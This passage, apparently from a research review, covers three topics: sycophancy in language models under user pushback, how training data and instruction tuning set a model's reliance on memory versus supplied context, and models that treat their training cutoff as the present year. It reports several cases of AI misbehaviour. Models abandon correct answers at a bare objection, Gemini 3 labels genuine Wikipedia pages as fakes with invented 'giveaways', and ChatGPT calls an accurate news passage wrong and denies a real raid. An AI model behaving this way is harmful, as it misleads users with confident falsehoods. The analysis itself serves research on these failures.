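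News accounts differ on how often this happened. Kitson (2026), in *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*, writes that eight out of 10 models changed their responses. Global Issues reports more carefully that, of the answers that changed, about eight in 10 did so at the first sign of disagreement. Neither account gives the total number of answers that changed, so the second figure doesn't show how common this was. It would mean that 16 of every 100 correct answers changed at the first objection if 20 changed in all, but 72 if 90 did.

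The second version is still informative. A model that accepts an invented study has made a different mistake from one that gives in to simple disagreement, because even fabricated evidence is a kind of evidence. But most of the changes came at the first disagreement, before the researchers claimed any expertise or produced any evidence, so the objection alone must have been enough to change those answers.

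*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) gives a less alarming picture. It analyzes 103,939 replies from eight models, two of which also ran with maximum reasoning, on the same 200 items and under 13 kinds of pressure. The models gave up well-established facts only 1.3% of the time, but they endorsed users' personal choices in 77.0% of conversations. On logic puzzles, they conceded more often when refuting the user's answer took more clues. A single sycophancy score for each model would average these different situations together.

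The two studies may not conflict. Even at a 1.3% rate, a model asked many questions would give way occasionally, so "every model gave way" can still be true. The difference could also come from the questions. Climate science has many well-established facts, but also claims that take several steps to check, and models seem to be weaker on those claims. Global Issues reports that even the strongest systems scored only 71% to 77% at judging whether evidence supported or contradicted a scientific claim.

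Most of the concessions on hard puzzles came from models that couldn't reliably solve them, so conceding may be partly reasonable. A model that is no better than chance on a puzzle has little reason to prefer its own answer to the user's, although it would do better to say that it doesn't know.

### Evidence or insistence?

Models sometimes change their answers when a user asks only "Are you sure?", which gives no information about the question. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking this changed 4% to 11% of answers, while explicit false claims from a user changed 15% to 34%. *Not One Belief* finds that challenges that contained no information turned correct answers into wrong ones without turning wrong answers into correct ones. This suggests the models were not checking their work, which should have corrected some mistakes. A user's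 doubt may still be a good reason to reconsider, since people tend to question answers that look wrong.

Even the 4% to 11% may overstate the effect of the challenge. Models sometimes give a different answer when someone asks the same question again, so an experiment needs a control in which the conversation continues without any pressure. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) compares the designs of earlier studies and finds that some have no such control. One of these studies tried five ways of disputing an answer on ten models but did not measure how often the answers would have changed without a challenge.

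An experiment also has to establish the model's initial position. *SPINE* (2026), which applies pressure over many turns, counts giving in as sycophancy only if the model first stated the correct position, and treats an answer that was wrong from the start as ignorance. Under this rule, models resisted pressure to endorse stereotypes better than pressure to accept false factual premises.

When a user contradicts a model that has correctly named Canberra as Australia's capital, the model may adopt the user's mistake and answer "Sydney", or it may only lose confidence and answer "I'm not certain". *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) distinguishes these cases. Letting the models reason before answering made all three less likely to go from a correct answer to uncertainty, but its effect on how often they adopted the user's mistake varied by model.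 Telling Qwen not to be sycophantic raised its share of correct answers by up to 7.2 percentage points.

The best way to separate the effect of evidence from the effect of insistence is to vary one while holding the other constant. Suppose a model is 70% sure of its answer to a yes-or-no question, and an adviser disagrees. Bayes' rule gives the confidence the model should then have in its answer, which depends on how often the adviser is right.

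| Adviser's accuracy | Model's confidence in its answer after one objection | After the adviser repeats the objection |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 60% | 61% | 61% |
| 90% | 21% | 21% |

A model that responds to evidence should change its answer far more often in the bottom row than in the top one, and repetition should make no difference. If the model responds to insistence instead, it would change its answer at about the same rate in every row, and more often with each repetition. The experimenter should also include questions on which the adviser is right and the model is wrong, because otherwise a model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score.

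*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* describes a 2026 study in which models saw advice from a fictitious model with a stated accuracy. The researchers compared the result with the same conversation after neutralizing the content of the advice. They also either planted a wrong answer as the tested model's own or hid the answer it had given, which helps to show whether a model is defending a belief or just something it appears to have said. But the adviser always proposed an answer, so the design can't measure the effect of bare insistence, where someone objects without proposing an answer.

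Existing results suggest that models respond to both, in proportions that depend on how well they can check the claim. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, the type of item was the strongest predictor of whether a model would concede. Removing it from the statistical analysis lowered a standard measure of fit by 0.485, compared with 0.139 for the model family and 0.009 for the user's tactic. If some tactics gave the models better reasons than others, this had little effect on whether they conceded. But in the two models run with maximum reasoning, concessions on the hardest puzzles fell to zero, from 19.2% in one and 12.5% in the other. With enough room to work through the clues, they could check the answer themselves instead of relying on the user.

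## What in the training data teaches a model to trust its memory or its input?

Training teaches a model to rely on whichever source better predicts the next word. If the earlier part of a document usually reveals the answer, the model learns to use its context. If the context is sometimes wrong, or adds nothing to what the model already knows, it learns to rely on its parametric knowledge. Instruction tuning then changes the balance again, and can shift it first toward one source and then toward the other.

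### Copying and recall

Suppose a training document mentions twice that an invented woman called Maria Keller comes from Lyon. At the first mention, nothing earlier in the document indicates the city, so the model can predict it only if its weights already hold the fact. A model without the fact that spreads its probability evenly over 200 cities gives Lyon 0.5%, which adds −log 0.005, or 5.3, to the loss. At the second mention, the answer is already in the context, and a model that uses it might give Lyon 99%, which adds only 0.01.

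The loss is the same whether the model recalled the city or copied it, but copying is easier to learn. A single rule, finding the earlier mention of the same name and repeating the city that went with it, works for everyone, including people the model has never come across. Recall needs a separate fact for each person, plus some way of retrieving it. First mentions push the weights toward recall because there is nothing to copy yet, while repeated mentions mostly push them toward copying, at least until recall is good enough to compete.

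### Fifty thousand invented people

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, tested this account by training a small 8-layer model from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people. Each person had a birth date, a birth city, a university and a degree subject. The researchers used different sentence patterns for the training texts, supplied contexts and test questions, so the model could not succeed by memorizing a sentence word for word.

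Every 100 training steps, the researchers gave the model three tests on a sample of 200 people. In the recall test, the model answered questions about someone from the training data without any context. In the reading test, it got a paragraph about someone it had never seen, along with paragraphs about two other strangers as a distraction. In the conflict test, it got a paragraph about someone from the training data, but with the details changed.

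When each training document described a person only once, the model learned to recall facts from memory but not to use facts from its input. It therefore always answered from memory when the two conflicted.

The researchers then trained a model on documents that each contained two differently worded paragraphs about each of three people, in shuffled order. With only one person per document, the model could have repeated the last city it saw without checking whose it was. This model learned to read details from the document before it learned to recall them from memory. When a paragraph was altered to contradict what the model had memorized, the model consistently followed the paragraph, even though it gave the correct details an average probability of 99.8% when it had no paragraph to read. Its training documents had never contradicted themselves, so copying had never led to a wrong prediction.

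### One wrong detail in a hundred

Real documents contain typos, outdated figures and other inconsistencies. To imitate them, Kim and colleagues replaced 1%, 5% or 10% of the details in the first paragraph about a person with random ones and left the later paragraph unchanged. Even at 1%, the model followed the context early in training, then switched to memory as its recall improved.

A short calculation shows why such a low error rate is enough. Let m be the chance that memory is right and e the chance that the earlier paragraph is wrong. If the two disagree, and one of them is right, the odds in favor of memory are

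m · e / ((1 − m) · (1 − e))

provided their mistakes are independent. With an error rate of 1% and a memory that is right 90% of the time, the odds are 1 to 11, so the model should copy. When memory reaches 99%, the odds are even. At 99.7%, which was the trained model's average confidence, memory is right in 77% of disagreements. With an error rate of zero, the odds are zero however good memory is, which explains why the model trained on consistent documents never learned to trust its memory over a paragraph.

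The errors also did some damage. By the end of training at 1%, the model passed the reading test only 31.5% of the time. Early on, when it had to name a stranger's birth city, its attention went mainly to the city in the supplied paragraph. Later it shifted to the stranger's name, although the model had nothing to recall about that person. This is probably because it could by then recall nearly everyone in the training data, so copying no longer improved its predictions much. Kim and colleagues suggest that the unused skill faded, partly because of weight decay, a common training setting that keeps shrinking the weights unless the data push them back up.

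### Rare people keep copying useful

Everyone appeared equally often in those documents, unlike people on the web. The researchers therefore made some people much more common than others, following a Zipf distribution, in which the person at rank r appears in proportion to 1/r. With 50,000 people, the most common 5% receive about 74% of all mentions and the least common 5% receive less than half a percent. The model can't learn the rare people well enough to recall them, so copying from the input always remains useful.

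This raised accuracy on the reading test from 31.5% to 84.0% at an error rate of 1%. Accuracy rose less at higher error rates, from 16.8% to 63.9% at 5% and from 14.1% to 57.4% at 10%.

When its memory and the context conflicted, the model now learned to answer from memory for the most common 5% of people but kept following the context for the rarest 5%, sometimes even when it could have recalled the right answer. With a skewed distribution but no errors, the model mostly followed the context, however confident it was in the remembered answer.

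| Training documents | In a conflict, the model follows | Reading about strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Each fact once | Memory | Not learned |
| Facts repeated | Context | Learned early |
| Repeated, 1% wrong | Context at first, then memory | 31.5% at the end |
| Repeated, skewed | Mostly context | Not given |
| Repeated, 1% wrong, skewed | Memory for common people, context for rare ones | 84.0% at the end |

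The training data needs all three properties. Repetition teaches the model to copy from its input, errors teach it not to copy blindly, and people who rarely appear in the data keep it from abandoning copying altogether.

The result depends on the settings. With 100,000 or 200,000 people instead of 50,000, the model learned to read but never developed strong recall. With a much weaker skew, its reading declined again, and with a much stronger one, its recall failed to develop. The result doesn't justify using 1% in real training data, which are far larger and more varied.

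The invented world is also simpler than ours because its facts never change. Nobody moves to a new university, for example, so a paragraph that contradicts a well-learned fact is always mistaken, and a model trained this way has good reason to trust its memory on familiar subjects. In real text, a contradiction can be a mistake or reflect a change in the facts, and these experiments can't show how a model would learn to tell the difference.

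### Should developers clean their data less?

Kim and colleagues warn that aggressive deduplication and balancing of training data may weaken a model's ability to use both its memory and its input. The warning about balancing follows fairly directly from the experiments, since making every subject equally common caused the model's use of its input to fade. The warning about deduplication follows less directly, because developers usually remove copies of whole documents or long passages, not a birth year that appears in a biography's opening and again in a later chapter. Rewriting web pages as fact sheets that state each fact once might be a bigger risk.

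The results also don't mean that developers should leave falsehoods in the training data. Training on an article that gives the same wrong birth year throughout still rewards copying, because the second mention matches the first. A model learns that its context can be wrong only from documents that contradict themselves. We therefore can't infer how often copying fails from Mohsin and colleagues' estimate that 2 to 3% of factual claims in web text are false.

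At least in this line of work, nobody has yet tested the warning by training models on differently cleaned versions of a real corpus. Kim and colleagues did examine Pythia, a family of open models with released copies from throughout pretraining. They tested these copies on the capitals of real countries, on invented countries described only in the prompt, and on real countries paired with the wrong capital. As in the small experiment, Pythia learned to use information in the prompt before it learned to recall facts, and it shifted from context to memory as training went on. It kept its ability to answer questions about invented countries, as the model trained on all three properties mostly did. Another open model, OLMo-7B, developed in much the same way. These results make the small experiment a more believable account of real pretraining, but they can't prove the cause because web text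 differs from the invented biographies in so many ways.

The larger Pythia models ended pretraining with a stronger preference for memory, as one would expect if they recall more facts and recall them more reliably. Longpre and colleagues saw a similar pattern across T5 model sizes.

### Why context reliance rises and then falls

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) found in *Context-Parametric Inversion* that instruction tuning makes a model rely more on what the user supplies, but only for a while. Tuning should have this effect because many requests, such as totaling the price of a trip from an itinerary, make no sense without the supplied text. The researchers tuned three open models, each with about 7 billion weights, on three common sets of instruction examples and tested them every 50 steps on contexts that contradicted well-known facts.

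One context described an earthquake in 2030 that destroys Kabul, after which the Afghan government moves to Herat. Another told the life of Leonardo da Vinci under the name Enrico Fermi, and the model had to answer who painted the *Mona Lisa*. A third type of test had no document. The model had to produce a saying that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" but ends in "heavy", which required resisting a familiar phrase.

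Before tuning, Llama 2 followed the context on these tests about 30% of the time. The figure rose to 60% early in tuning on the Tulu dataset, then fell to around 35%. On the passages about altered world events alone, it rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining. The model's average score on standard tests of mathematics, knowledge, reasoning and reading kept improving throughout, so a developer who watched only those scores would have missed the decline. The peak often came well before the model had gone through the data once, so ordinary overfitting is an unlikely cause.

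Goyal and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations for why a model's reliance on context declines during tuning. The first is that the model memorizes facts during tuning that contradict the test passages. They removed every example that mentioned a country or its capital, about 5% of the Alpaca dataset, but the model's reliance on context for questions about capitals still rose and then fell. The second is that too few training examples include a context. About 30% of Alpaca's examples include one, and reliance still declined when the model was trained on only those. It declined even with SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset in which the passage always contains the answer word for word.

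The problem was that the model didn't need many of these contexts. It can say which instrument Einstein played without reading a passage that says he loved the violin, but it would need the passage if the question were about someone called Emmy. The researchers measured how well the model could predict each answer without the context, and removed the quarter of examples it predicted best. With the remaining context examples from Alpaca, context reliance barely fell, and with those from SQuAD it didn't fall at all. The smaller datasets can't explain this, because the earlier cut to 30% of Alpaca had removed far more data and the decline remained.

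A model needs some contexts only for the start of an answer. If the context names a country and the task is to list its five top goalscorers, the model needs the context to predict the first name. During training, the correct first name is then part of the model's input, and the model can predict the other four from it.

### Why the useful examples lose their influence

The loss explains the timing. An example's effect on the weights grows with 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. Suppose that at the start of tuning the model gives "violin" 10% for Emmy and 90% for Einstein. Emmy's example has an effect of 0.9 and Einstein's 0.1, so training mostly teaches the model to read the answer from its input. A little later, the model might give "violin" 99% for Emmy and 95% for Einstein. Einstein's example now has five times the effect of Emmy's, and if memory is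 the stronger clue to his instrument, the quickest way to reduce the remaining loss is to use memory more.

Goyal and colleagues worked this out mathematically for a model with one attention layer. Its input might be "Bangkok, Thailand, capital", where Bangkok is the context and Thailand the subject. The scores for possible answers are

z = a_c · v(c) + a_s · v(s) + a_r · v(r)

where each a is the share of attention on the context, the subject or the relation ("capital"), and each v is the set of scores that this word contributes. For a fact the model doesn't know, v(s) gives no help, so the loss falls only if a_c grows. For a fact it knows well, v(s) favors the right answer more strongly than v(c) does, so the loss falls if attention moves back to the subject. They prove that attention to the context rises after one training step and that the next step pushes it back. When a context then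 says that the capital is Chiang Mai, the extra attention on "Thailand" favors Bangkok.

The proof covers only two steps, assumes at least as many unfamiliar facts as familiar ones, and uses a learning rate chosen to make the reversal happen. It therefore shows that the mechanism can work, but not how strong it is in a real model. The filtering experiment is still the best evidence for the explanation. In Llama 2, the average attention to the context also rose and then fell, though the researchers do not claim that this caused the change in its answers.

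Their remedies helped only partly. Adding examples whose contexts contradict known facts, equal to 10% of Alpaca, improved results on the altered biographies, which resemble the added examples, but not on the familiar sayings. It also cut accuracy on SQuAD from 76% to 62%, because there the true answer and the passage's answer are usually the same. In Tulu, the added examples made up only 1% of the data and made little difference. Updating only the weights that control where attention goes helped on altered world events but not on biographies or sayings, and it can lower scores on standard tests. Prompting the model to answer only from the context didn't prevent the decline. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), training entirely on examples that need their context made Vicuna-7B more faithful but lowered its instruction-following scores by 37.9%. Later work such as *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*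 (2025) still uses contradictory examples to correct the balance between memory and input.

### Do the two studies conflict?

Kim and colleagues also tuned real models on Tulu, and their results seem to contradict the decline in context reliance. Before tuning, Pythia-6.9B gave its remembered capital 86.8% of the time when the prompt supplied a wrong one. After tuning, it did so 18.3% of the time, and the share of answers that followed the prompt rose from 5.3% to 77.7%. OLMo-7B's use of memory also fell, from 55.1% to 21.4%. Goyal and colleagues used the same version of Pythia and the same dataset but reported that context reliance falls.

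The two findings are compatible, because Kim and colleagues compared only the start and end of tuning, while Goyal and colleagues followed the whole course. Llama 2 rose from 30% to 60% and then fell to 35%, so measuring it only at the start and end would have shown a small increase. Pythia may have followed the prompt even more often partway through tuning than it did at the end. Testing it every 50 steps with Kim and colleagues' questions would show whether it did.

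The size of the change is harder to reconcile. In Goyal and colleagues' runs, Pythia's reliance on context for capitals never got much above 60%, compared with the 77.7% that Kim and colleagues measured at the end. But Kim and colleagues put false pairs of countries and capitals in the prompt, whereas Goyal and colleagues wrote passages with an invented history, such as one that makes Lyon the capital of France. The training runs may also have differed in length or settings, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

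Instruction tuning doesn't always increase context reliance. Most of the instruction-tuned models that Du and colleagues tested followed users' false claims less often than the pretrained versions did. Those models came from several developers, who had tuned them on different data, and testing a model with a user's unsupported claim is different from testing it with a background passage.

The two explanations are also more similar than they seem. Kim and colleagues suggest that instruction data usually encourage a model to follow its context, which would explain the rise. Goyal and colleagues attribute the fall to examples that the model can answer just as well from memory. In the error-free version of the invented biographies, the model eventually memorized the facts about everyone in the training data, so it no longer needed the first paragraph to predict the second. Goyal and colleagues'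 reasoning suggests that it might then return to relying on memory, but it kept following the context.

The difference may be that copying worked perfectly in those short, simple documents, so memory had no remaining loss to reduce. A passage from an ordinary instruction dataset is harder to read, and a model may well recall which instrument Einstein played more reliably than it can find the answer in the passage. If so, training increases reliance on memory whenever memory predicts better than reading does, either because the context contains errors or because the model isn't yet good at using it. Neither team tested this directly. One test would be to make the biographies longer and harder to follow without adding errors, and see whether the preference for memory appears.

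A model's preference for its memory or its input is easy to change after pretraining. Kim and colleagues took a model pretrained on biographies with 1% errors and trained it for 500 steps on error-free biographies of only 1,000 people, which weakened its preference for memory. They also did the reverse, training a model on biographies with errors after pretraining it on error-free ones. That model had nearly always followed the context, but it began to rely on its memory, especially for the facts it was most confident about.

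### Text marked as the user's

After instruction tuning, a model can also become worse at using its input even when nothing there contradicts its memory. *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) traced one cause to the chat template, the markers that show which parts of a conversation the user wrote and which the model wrote. Pretraining text contains few such markers, so a model learns most of what they mean during instruction tuning.

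The researchers hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park inside a long, unrelated text and asked the model about it. They tested the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of eight open models, with 400 combinations of text length and sentence position. Most of the tuned models made more errors than their pretrained versions. When the researchers removed the template that marks text as coming from a user, the tuned models improved, and some did better than the pretrained ones. The tuned models could still find the sentence, but they did so less reliably when the template was present.

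With the template, the models paid less attention to the user's text and more to their own side of the conversation. Wang and colleagues then increased the attention to the user's text. In a 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2, this raised the share of key words the model found from 92.1% to 93.8%, while removing the template raised it to 95.8%, so lower attention explains at most part of the loss. Increasing the attention also slightly lowered scores on questions that require adding or sorting numbers from a passage.

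Their explanation resembles that of Goyal and colleagues. Many instruction examples have responses that a model could give without relying much on the user's text. Judged by how much attention each response paid to the user's words, only 10% to 23% of the examples in three popular datasets depended strongly on context. (The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and attention is an imperfect sign of what a model uses.)

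The researchers then added a special marker to those examples in training. A user can include the same marker in a request to tell the model to read closely. The marker improved reading scores in most comparisons. For the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, trained on a collection of ChatGPT conversations, the share of key words found rose from 34% to 70%. But that model's score for general conversation fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10, perhaps because the marked examples were few and unusual. The conversation score rose in six of nine comparisons, though.

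These tests measure whether a model can find and use information in its input, not whether it favors that information over its memory when the two conflict. A model could get better at finding the sentence about the sandwich without becoming more likely to answer that London is the capital of France when its input contains that claim.

### Longer context windows

The amount of text a model sees at once in training, its context window, also affects how much it stores in its weights. If the earlier chapters of a novel are in view, a model can look up a character's home town instead of remembering it. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, suspected that models trained with more useful text in view would memorize less. They call this the information abundance paradox.

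They trained models with 20 million to 750 million weights on 10 billion tokens of long books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. The window ranged from 512 to 32,768 tokens, doubling each time. Models of the same size started from the same weights and trained on the same amount of text for the same number of steps.

Longer windows improved performance at first and then reduced it in models of every size. Scores on closed-book multiple-choice questions, which supply no background text, and on a set of language-understanding tasks peaked at a window of about 2,048 tokens. The models predicted ordinary text best at about 8,192 tokens.

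Sequence length alone can't explain the pattern. When Uzunoglu and colleagues kept the sequences long but removed the useful distant text, both the early gain and the later loss disappeared. They did find some evidence that the best window depends on the length of the test items. Most of the test questions were short, and models trained on long texts may get worse at short ones. The largest of these models is tiny by current standards, and a window of 2,048 tokens may not be the best choice for a model with a thousand times as many weights.

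They also proved a modest result about what longer windows make possible. Let I_k(ρ) be the smallest amount of information about the task that the weights must hold for the average error to stay at or below ρ, when the model sees k tokens. Then for any longer window m,

I_m(ρ) ≤ I_k(ρ)

because a model with the longer window could always ignore the extra text and do exactly what the model with the shorter one does. More text in view can never increase the minimum that a model has to store. For the same reason, a student who may bring two pages of notes to an exam never has to memorize more than one who may bring a single page. But the student might memorize just as much anyway. The proof shows that a model can get by with less in its weights, and only experiments can show whether it does.

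When very small models were trained on artificial tasks, seeing more worked examples made them more dependent on those examples if the task was to manipulate bits or strings of letters. It had almost no effect on single-digit arithmetic, and only a localized effect on a simple letter-shifting cipher. In the tasks where dependence grew, the average size of the training updates had fallen. The researchers take this as a sign that the examples gave the model an easier solution. Adding context doesn't weaken a model's memory if the rule is just as easy to learn without it.

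### Training with useful documents

A book contains both relevant and irrelevant text, so Uzunoglu and colleagues used fine-tuning to separate the effect of relevance from that of length. They trained five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, on hard exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Each question came with eight documents, of which none, four or all eight were from the same field as the question. They then tested the models on new questions with documents that supported the right answer, with documents that supported a wrong one, and with no documents.

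Models trained with eight relevant documents did better than the others when the documents supported the right answer, but worse when the documents were missing or misleading. The researchers call this "context addiction". Performance without relevant documents still dropped when the researchers filled the prompt with irrelevant ones, so the change of format alone doesn't explain the loss.

A model whose training documents are all from the wrong field learns that documents are useless, so it may resist misleading ones because it tends to ignore documents, rather than because it judges them well. It also gained less from correct documents. Each model in the comparison adapted to the documents it was trained with, and which one is preferable depends on how reliable the documents will be in use.

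This result differs from that of Goyal and colleagues, whose models came to rely on memory after training on relevant passages. The reason is probably what the models already knew. Many of Goyal and colleagues' passages repeated familiar facts, while small Qwen models can't answer many hard exam questions from memory, so the documents gave them information they lacked. Whether training with a relevant document teaches a model to rely on its input or its memory seems to depend on whether the model needs the document.

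### From feed-forward layers to attention

Training with useful context also changes which weights learn. Each layer of a language model has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part can bring "Lyon" forward from an earlier sentence, while the feed-forward part processes each word's position separately, without access to the rest of the text. Earlier research associates the feed-forward part with stored facts, such as a link from "Maria Keller" to "Lyon".

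During training, each part receives a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change in its weights that would reduce the loss. Uzunoglu and colleagues compared the two with the ratio

R = average gradient size in the feed-forward parts / average gradient size in the attention parts

A lower R means relatively more of the pressure to change falls on attention. In pretraining, R fell as the window grew, for all four model sizes. In fine-tuning, R was lower with eight relevant documents than with none, and the difference was statistically significant in 19 of 20 comparisons.

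This may be because attention can copy the answer from a document when there is one, which leaves little error for training to reduce by storing the fact in the feed-forward layers. Without a document, the model can improve its prediction only by storing more. After training with relevant documents, the Qwen models also attended more to documents when answering new questions, especially in their middle layers.

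A ratio of gradients shows which weights training pushes to change, but not how those changes affect the model's answers. The researchers therefore trained three of the smaller Qwen models with eight relevant documents, updating only one part of the model at a time. Models trained only in their feed-forward parts did better without documents and lost less accuracy when the documents were misleading. Models trained only in their attention parts did better with supporting documents but were more easily misled. Since the training data were the same, the difference must come from which weights could change.

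The result also fits Kaplan and colleagues' finding that a model learned just 1% of new facts when they updated only its attention layers. The division isn't strict, though, because attention also helps retrieve stored facts by carrying a person's name to the place where the model has to answer. Kim and colleagues' model attended more to names as it came to rely on memory. More attention therefore doesn't always mean more reading, because it may go to the name in the question instead of the document.

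## Why do some models treat their training cutoff as the present?

A model learns from text written before its training cutoff, but people use it after that date. Next-word training does not prepare it for this gap. The model best predicts a news article from 2023 by assuming that the year is 2023, and assuming a year after the cutoff never improves its predictions during this training. Unless later training or the prompt supplies the date, the model can infer it only from old text.

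In January 2026, a commonly used version of ChatGPT had a training cutoff of September 2024, 16 months earlier. A model like that will lack recent facts, but this doesn't explain why some models deny them. A sailor who had been at sea for 16 months wouldn't know who had won the latest Nobel Prizes, but would know they had been awarded.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

On November 17, 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. According to a TechCrunch report that BusinessGhana republished, the model's pretraining data went only through 2024, and it insisted that the year was still 2024. Karpathy showed it news articles, images and Google search results. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes his post, in which he recalls that the model dismissed real Wikipedia entries as AI-generated and listed the "dead giveaways".

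Karpathy then realized that he had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. With search on, Gemini checked the headlines itself, accepted that the year was 2025 and replied, "My internal clock was wrong."

Bayesian updating makes the sudden reversal less surprising. Suppose Gemini assigns a 1% probability to the year being 2025. If it is 2025, the chance that a user can produce such articles is 0.9. If it isn't, the user may be playing a joke with an image generator, and the chance is perhaps 0.6. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the articles raise the probability only to 1.5%. More articles from the same user add little, because one person could have faked them all. Results from the model's own search are harder to fake. If the chance of seeing them is 0.9 in 2025 and 0.01 otherwise, they raise the probability from 1.5% to 58%.

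This can't excuse the starting figure of 1%, or the signs of forgery the model claimed to find in genuine pictures. It was producing evidence to fit a conclusion it had already settled on rather than exercising caution.

Karpathy suspects that he had an early version with a stale system prompt (the developer's standing instructions at the start of the context). If that prompt gave a date in 2024, Gemini was using its developer's date over a user's, which is a different mistake from treating its cutoff as the present. But an older Gemini model had already behaved similarly. In April 2025, a user of Google's developer forum posted *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, which quotes the model's reasoning about a script. The model attributed dates in 2025 to a faulty clock on the user's machine. When the user questioned this, the model apologized but kept working from a date in 2024, describing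 April 3, 2025 as "only about a year from now".

### News read as fiction

Users of Gemini 3 have also noticed that, with search on, the model may answer a question about recent events correctly while the summary of its reasoning describes the search results as satire, a simulated future or a test.

In that case, the model uses the reports without treating them as true. This doesn't affect the answer if someone only wants a minister's name, but it matters for tasks that depend on the reports being true. For example, an assistant that treats a real flood warning as part of an exercise could summarize it accurately and still plan a drive through the flooded valley.

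The summaries are limited evidence that this is happening. They condense a longer text, and even the full text of a model's reasoning may not match what determined its answer. "This may be fiction" could be one passing thought among several. The reports also come from users who noticed something strange, so they can't show how common it is. A better test would be to ask about the same events later, in a new task, with the search results still in the context but not mentioned.

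### A prize and a capture

Sometimes the disbelief appears in the model's answer. On January 6, 2026, Earp described asking ChatGPT 5.2 why the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado had received the Nobel Peace Prize (*Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?*, 2026). It replied that she hadn't, and that he must mean the Sakharov Prize, a human rights award from the European Parliament. Earp pasted in a *New York Times* passage that mentioned her Nobel. ChatGPT called the passage "factually wrong", suggested that the newspaper had mixed up the two prizes, and recommended a correction.

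Machado did win the Sakharov Prize in 2024, and this made the error worse because it gave the model a way to explain why a good newspaper would be wrong. A model with no information about her might have accepted the passage.

Earp's experience differs from the results of Jeripity Venkata's experiments, in which GPT-5.5 usually went along with a single false sentence, even after giving its own answer. A single conversation can't show why ChatGPT behaved differently, or whether it would usually have accepted the passage.

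Three days earlier, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, WIRED had asked several chatbots about the raid. It used the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and also asked the search service Perplexity, according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Perplexity suggested that such claims came from "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* reports that Claude and Gemini got the news right.

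WIRED considered the wrong answers normal for models with old training data. Columbia University's Tow Center disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). Two days after the raid, the center put the same question to ChatGPT, which searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI had probably not retrained the model by then, so the center attributes the wrong answers to inconsistent use of search. Searching takes time and computing power, and an automated system selects the questions that need it. A Perplexity spokesperson told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and given it fewer resources.

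The comparison is imperfect because two days of news coverage had also made the event easier to find. But the center is surely right that a cutoff alone can't explain why the same product gave both answers. The two explanations may also be connected. If the system searches only when the model's own knowledge appears insufficient, a model that treats 2024 as the present will seldom trigger a search. A failure to search also doesn't explain the flat denial, since without search ChatGPT had no way to check whether the raid had happened.

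### Two ways to measure the current year

These episodes involve commercial products whose training data and system prompts are mostly secret. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford studied open models instead in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), and used two methods to measure the year each model assumes it is.

One measure uses verb tense. After "In 1960 there", a model will probably continue with "was", and after "In 2050 there" with "will". The tense-based year is the first year y for which

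P(was or were | "In y there") < P(is, are or will | "In y there")

Those five words account for over 90% of the probability on average, so ignoring the rest loses little. The other measure, the stated year, is the average answer to ten prompts that directly request the year, such as one asking for a story that begins with the current year.

In 13 pretrained models, the tense-based year missed the training cutoff by 10 months on average. An older method, which estimates the cutoff from how well a model predicts dated documents, missed by 2.7 years. Eight of the 13 tense-based years were one or two years too early, and one was too late. The years may skew early because people keep writing about a year well after it ends, so the training data contains less about the final months before a cutoff.

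Before instruction tuning, the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 gave widely varying answers for the current year, with a mean of 2011 and a standard deviation of 15 years across the prompts. After tuning, it always answered 2023, its cutoff year, and the probability it assigned to its answer rose from about 6% to 60%.

A model's factual knowledge can be out of date even by the standard of its own training data. Researchers asked OLMo 2 models about 18 things that change regularly, such as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics. The models' answers did not match any single year. The pretrained versions gave the answer that was current at their cutoff only 4% of the time, and a real but older one 81% of the time.

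### Where the two years come from

Pretraining sets the tense-based year. OLMo 2 was pretrained first on a large collection of web text and then on a smaller, curated one. The tense-based year moved from 2021 after the first stage to 2023 after the second in the 1-billion-weight model, and from 2022 to 2024 in the 7-billion-weight model. The researchers also counted how often the data for each stage paired a year with each tense. Counts of the exact phrase "In [year] there" implied 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second.

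To test what determines the stated year, the researchers retrained the smaller model on altered instruction-tuning data. They first removed every example that contained a number of 1,000 or more, which left 76% of the data. The model still gave a single year across all prompts that produced one, but it was 2021 instead of 2023. When they kept the examples and shifted all four-digit numbers by a fixed amount, the stated year shifted with them. Instruction tuning therefore teaches a model to answer consistently, and the years in the examples help determine which year it gives.

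### Changing the date

Van Adrichem and colleagues then tried to change both years at once. They put "The current year is" and a target year into the system prompt, for each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. A small OLMo 2 model they had tuned with such a system prompt stated the right year 94.6% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a version tuned without one.

The tense-based year matched the target in six of the 351 cases (1.7%). It always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so even those matches may have occurred only because the target happened to coincide with the year the model already treated as the present.

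They also tried fine-tuning on shifted years and two methods that edit selected weights directly. The table shows how often each method hit eight target years exactly.

| Method | Stated year | Tense-based year |
|---|---|---|
| Date in the system prompt | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Fine-tuning on shifted years | 7 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
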